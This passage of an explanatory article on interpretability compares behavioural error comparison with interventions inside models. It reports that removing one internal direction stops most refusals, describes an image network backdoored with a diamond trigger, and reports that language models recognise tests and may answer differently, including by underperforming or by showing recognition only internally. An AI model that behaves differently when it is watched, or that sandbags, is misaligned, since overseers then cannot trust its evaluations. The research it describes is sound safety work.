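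He and colleagues also tested how models refuse harmful requests. In each model, they looked for a direction, meaning a particular combination of internal values, that differed between harmful and harmless requests. In five models, they needed only 120 to 200 live interventions to certify that removing one direction would stop most refusals. The models refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests before the change and at most 1.4 percent after it. Nobody could have learned the effect of removing the direction from the original refusal rates alone. However, a response counted as a refusal only if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the start, so the test could have missed less direct ones. The test also doesn't show how the models recognise that a request is harmful.

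### Internal evidence can mislead too

Researchers often test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report its success rate. He and colleagues found that with 100 prompts, this method accepted 38 percent of false claims that were off by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16 percent.

Chance explains much of this. A set of heads that works on 89.5 percent of all prompts will work on more than 90 of 100 random prompts about 39 percent of the time. The problem gets worse when a researcher tries many sets and reports the best, since the best score is often partly luck. In the ten Pythia training runs, the search's own estimates would have led a researcher to accept 151 of 855 false claims. Most of those claims were more than half a point from the threshold.

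Recording internal activity may not be enough either if some parts remain hidden. He et al. built small networks in which recordings of the visible units depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities. Hidden units with fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same recordings as units with 0.64 and 0.5. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by changing a hidden unit, but not by making more recordings.

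The table compares the two methods.

| | Comparing errors | Intervening inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Answers | Internal states that the researcher can change |
| Materials | Labelled inputs, a reference system and enough errors | Pairs of prompts with different answers, and candidate components |
| Different architectures | Same test for all | New search for each model |
| Typical scale | At least 1,000 inputs per system | 32 to 45,000 interventions per certified claim, after a much larger search |
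| Best-supported conclusion | How the answers agree or differ on these kinds of input | What depends on particular components on these kinds of input |

### Finding shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They use pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If a model accepts both, we know it is wrong about one, even if we don't know which.

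Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement. We can see that both models contradicted themselves on these six pairs without knowing which statements are false. Since each pair contains only one false statement, both models must have accepted the same one. The models therefore share an error on at least 6 percent of the pairs, though the actual figure is 10 percent.

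The other four errors go undetected because at least one model gives a consistent answer. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller, they are wrong, but each has accepted one statement and rejected the other, as a correct model would. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the unlabelled answers can improve this lower bound without an assumption about which statements are true.

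With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the bound accounted for between 30 and 78 percent of their shared errors, depending on the test. But the bound is zero if either model never contradicts itself, however many errors the two share, so a low bound does not show that they share few errors. The method also requires pairs of statements that cannot both be true, since a model that accepts two true statements has made no error.

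### Which claims need evidence from inside?

Whether error comparison is enough depends on what the user wants to know.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The new version behaves differently from the old one | Both versions' answers to the same inputs, with repeated runs |
| Two checkers often fail together | Labelled answers from both |
| This model deserves closer study | An unusual error record |
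| The model doesn't use strategy S here | Answers that S would be very unlikely to produce |
| The model uses strategy S rather than strategy R | Answers to diagnostic inputs |
| These components carry the answer | Interventions on those components |
| No other mechanism lies behind the behaviour | A search inside the model that covers the alternatives |
| The model will behave the same way on a new kind of input | Tests on that kind of input, or an analysis that covers all inputs |

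Error comparison works well for detecting a change between versions of a model, because the old version serves as the reference. Suppose both versions get 900 of 1,000 questions right, but the new one fails on 40 that the old one got right and succeeds on 40 that the old one got wrong. Accuracy is the same, but κ is only 0.56. If two runs of the old version differ on only 20 questions, random variation is unlikely to explain the 80 differences between versions. A researcher who only wants to know whether the answers changed doesn't need labels. But the mechanism can change while the answers stay the same, because networks with different circuits can behave identically.

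Comparing errors can help show how well one model would check another, without any claim about how either model works. Developers often use one language model to check another, and the check fails when both make the same mistake. Suppose that systems A and B, which made 200 and 300 errors on 1,000 inputs and shared 150, were answering yes-or-no questions. If B checked A's answers, it would disagree with only 50 of A's 200 errors. If their errors were independent, it would disagree with about 140. B would miss the 150 shared errors whether they came from a shared strategy, similar training data or hard questions.

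Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in using a checker from another model family. They compared probes, which read a model's internal activity, for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so measuring a pair's shared errors is better than relying on the models having different developers.

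Error comparison can also help a researcher decide which models to search first, since a search may take half a million interventions. With 20 models to study, the researcher could start with those whose errors differ most from the reference system's, or with the few that do well on diagnostic inputs. Including a few models with ordinary error records would also be sensible, because an unintended mechanism may not cause unusual errors on the tested inputs.

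Rejecting a strategy is easier than establishing one. If a strategy should produce a certain wrong answer and the model reliably gives a different answer, we have good evidence against that strategy on those inputs, provided that slips and differences in information don't explain the result. But we can't reject every alternative this way. Even with access to the model's internals, showing that nothing else contributes to a behaviour requires a broad search. For example, ruling out every pair of attention heads takes a lot of work.

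Untested kinds of input are a problem for both methods. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with the network they had trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so 96 percent of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81 percent. They scored each similarity measure by how much higher its ratings were for versions of the network from the same side of the change than for versions from opposite sides. Comparing outputs scored only 0.09 on ordinary images and 0.62 on images with the diamond, but a researcher would have to know about the diamond to run the second test.

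Their measure based on the weights scored 0.24 without any images of diamonds, and 0.43 when they applied it only to the part of the network that produces the answer 9. The measure could help a researcher decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the trigger, and it requires an unchanged version of the network for comparison. For most models, nobody has a comparable way to check all inputs at once. The certificates from He and colleagues don't check all inputs either, since they cover only the kinds of prompts that the researcher samples.

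### Models that recognise a test

Error comparison assumes that a model makes the same kinds of errors in a test as in ordinary use. This is reasonable for an image classifier that always processes a given image in the same way. But a language model may detect signs of a test and answer differently, for example by checking its work more carefully or by giving wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.

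Developers have reported signs of such recognition for some time. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of Claude Haiku 4.5 tests. The tests put the model in extreme situations, such as one where it could commit blackmail. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

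More recent models also show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests and limitations, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also appears to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

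These findings come mostly from safety tests, so we don't know how much recognising a test changes ordinary errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic. A model that can't do a calculation won't manage it just because it recognises the test. But diagnostic inputs may be especially easy to recognise, because researchers design them to differ from the inputs models usually receive.

One check is to put the same questions into realistic requests and compare the errors with those from the original test. If the errors differ, the test record may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Matching errors are only modestly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both as tests.

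Internal methods can help here. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers looked for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity. They found them in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The model expressed recognition in its output in only about 1 percent of turns, while another 6.5 percent showed internal signs that it didn't express. Someone who read only the output would have missed most of these cases. But this result depends on having correctly identified which internal activity represents recognition, and a further 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous.

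### Using errors first and interventions second

Williams and colleagues argue that treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals is misleading. Researchers need to study behaviour to decide what a mechanism should explain, and patterns of failure help them choose between possible mechanisms. When researchers patch or ablate a component, they usually judge its role by how the model's answers change.

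Behaviour also helps researchers decide how to divide a model into parts. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, can find one broad pattern or several narrower ones depending on the settings. Williams and colleagues think there may be no single correct division, so they recommend judging each division by how well it helps us predict and change what the model does.

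An internal explanation checked against behavioural tests may be wrong in ways those tests miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a proposed explanation can reproduce a model's activity very closely on the tested inputs and still describe a different algorithm from the one the model uses. To reduce this risk, researchers should test an explanation on new inputs and with interventions that were not used to find it.

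Suppose a company's researchers want to know whether an open model subtracts by borrowing. They can start with its errors on problems like 52 − 38. If the model usually answers 14 and occasionally 24, they can reject the strategy of always taking the smaller digit from the larger, which would give 26. The occasional 24 suggests that the model sometimes borrows without reducing the tens.

The researchers can then look for attention heads that signal when the tens need reducing. They run the model on 52 − 38, but patch in the heads' outputs from 79 − 38, which needs no borrowing. The answer should change from 14 to 24 if the heads carry only the borrowing signal, or to 44 if they carry the finished tens digit, since 79 − 38 is 41. Because the two explanations predict different answers, the intervention can distinguish between them, as a diagnostic input would.

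The researchers next run a pilot to estimate how often the answer changes to 24. Before the final test, they write down the heads, the success rate they want to establish and the number of interventions they expect to need, as He and colleagues did. They then run the test on fresh problems, because a result from the search could have been luck.

If the claim passes, the researchers can use it to predict new errors. For example, the heads might carry a weaker signal when the model has to borrow across a zero, as in 502 − 38. The model should then make more errors on such problems, and its wrong answers should be those that result from failing to borrow. If the prediction fails, the explanation is incomplete, and the researchers have a new pattern of errors to explain. Even if the prediction succeeds, the model might use another procedure for much longer numbers, so they would need to test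 those separately.

Someone with only API access can complete the first stage but can't carry out the interventions. An outside auditor could ask the developer to run them without releasing the model's weights, because the certificates from He and colleagues require only a record of whether each intervention succeeded. But the auditor would need a way to check that the developer had run the interventions on the right model and reported every result.
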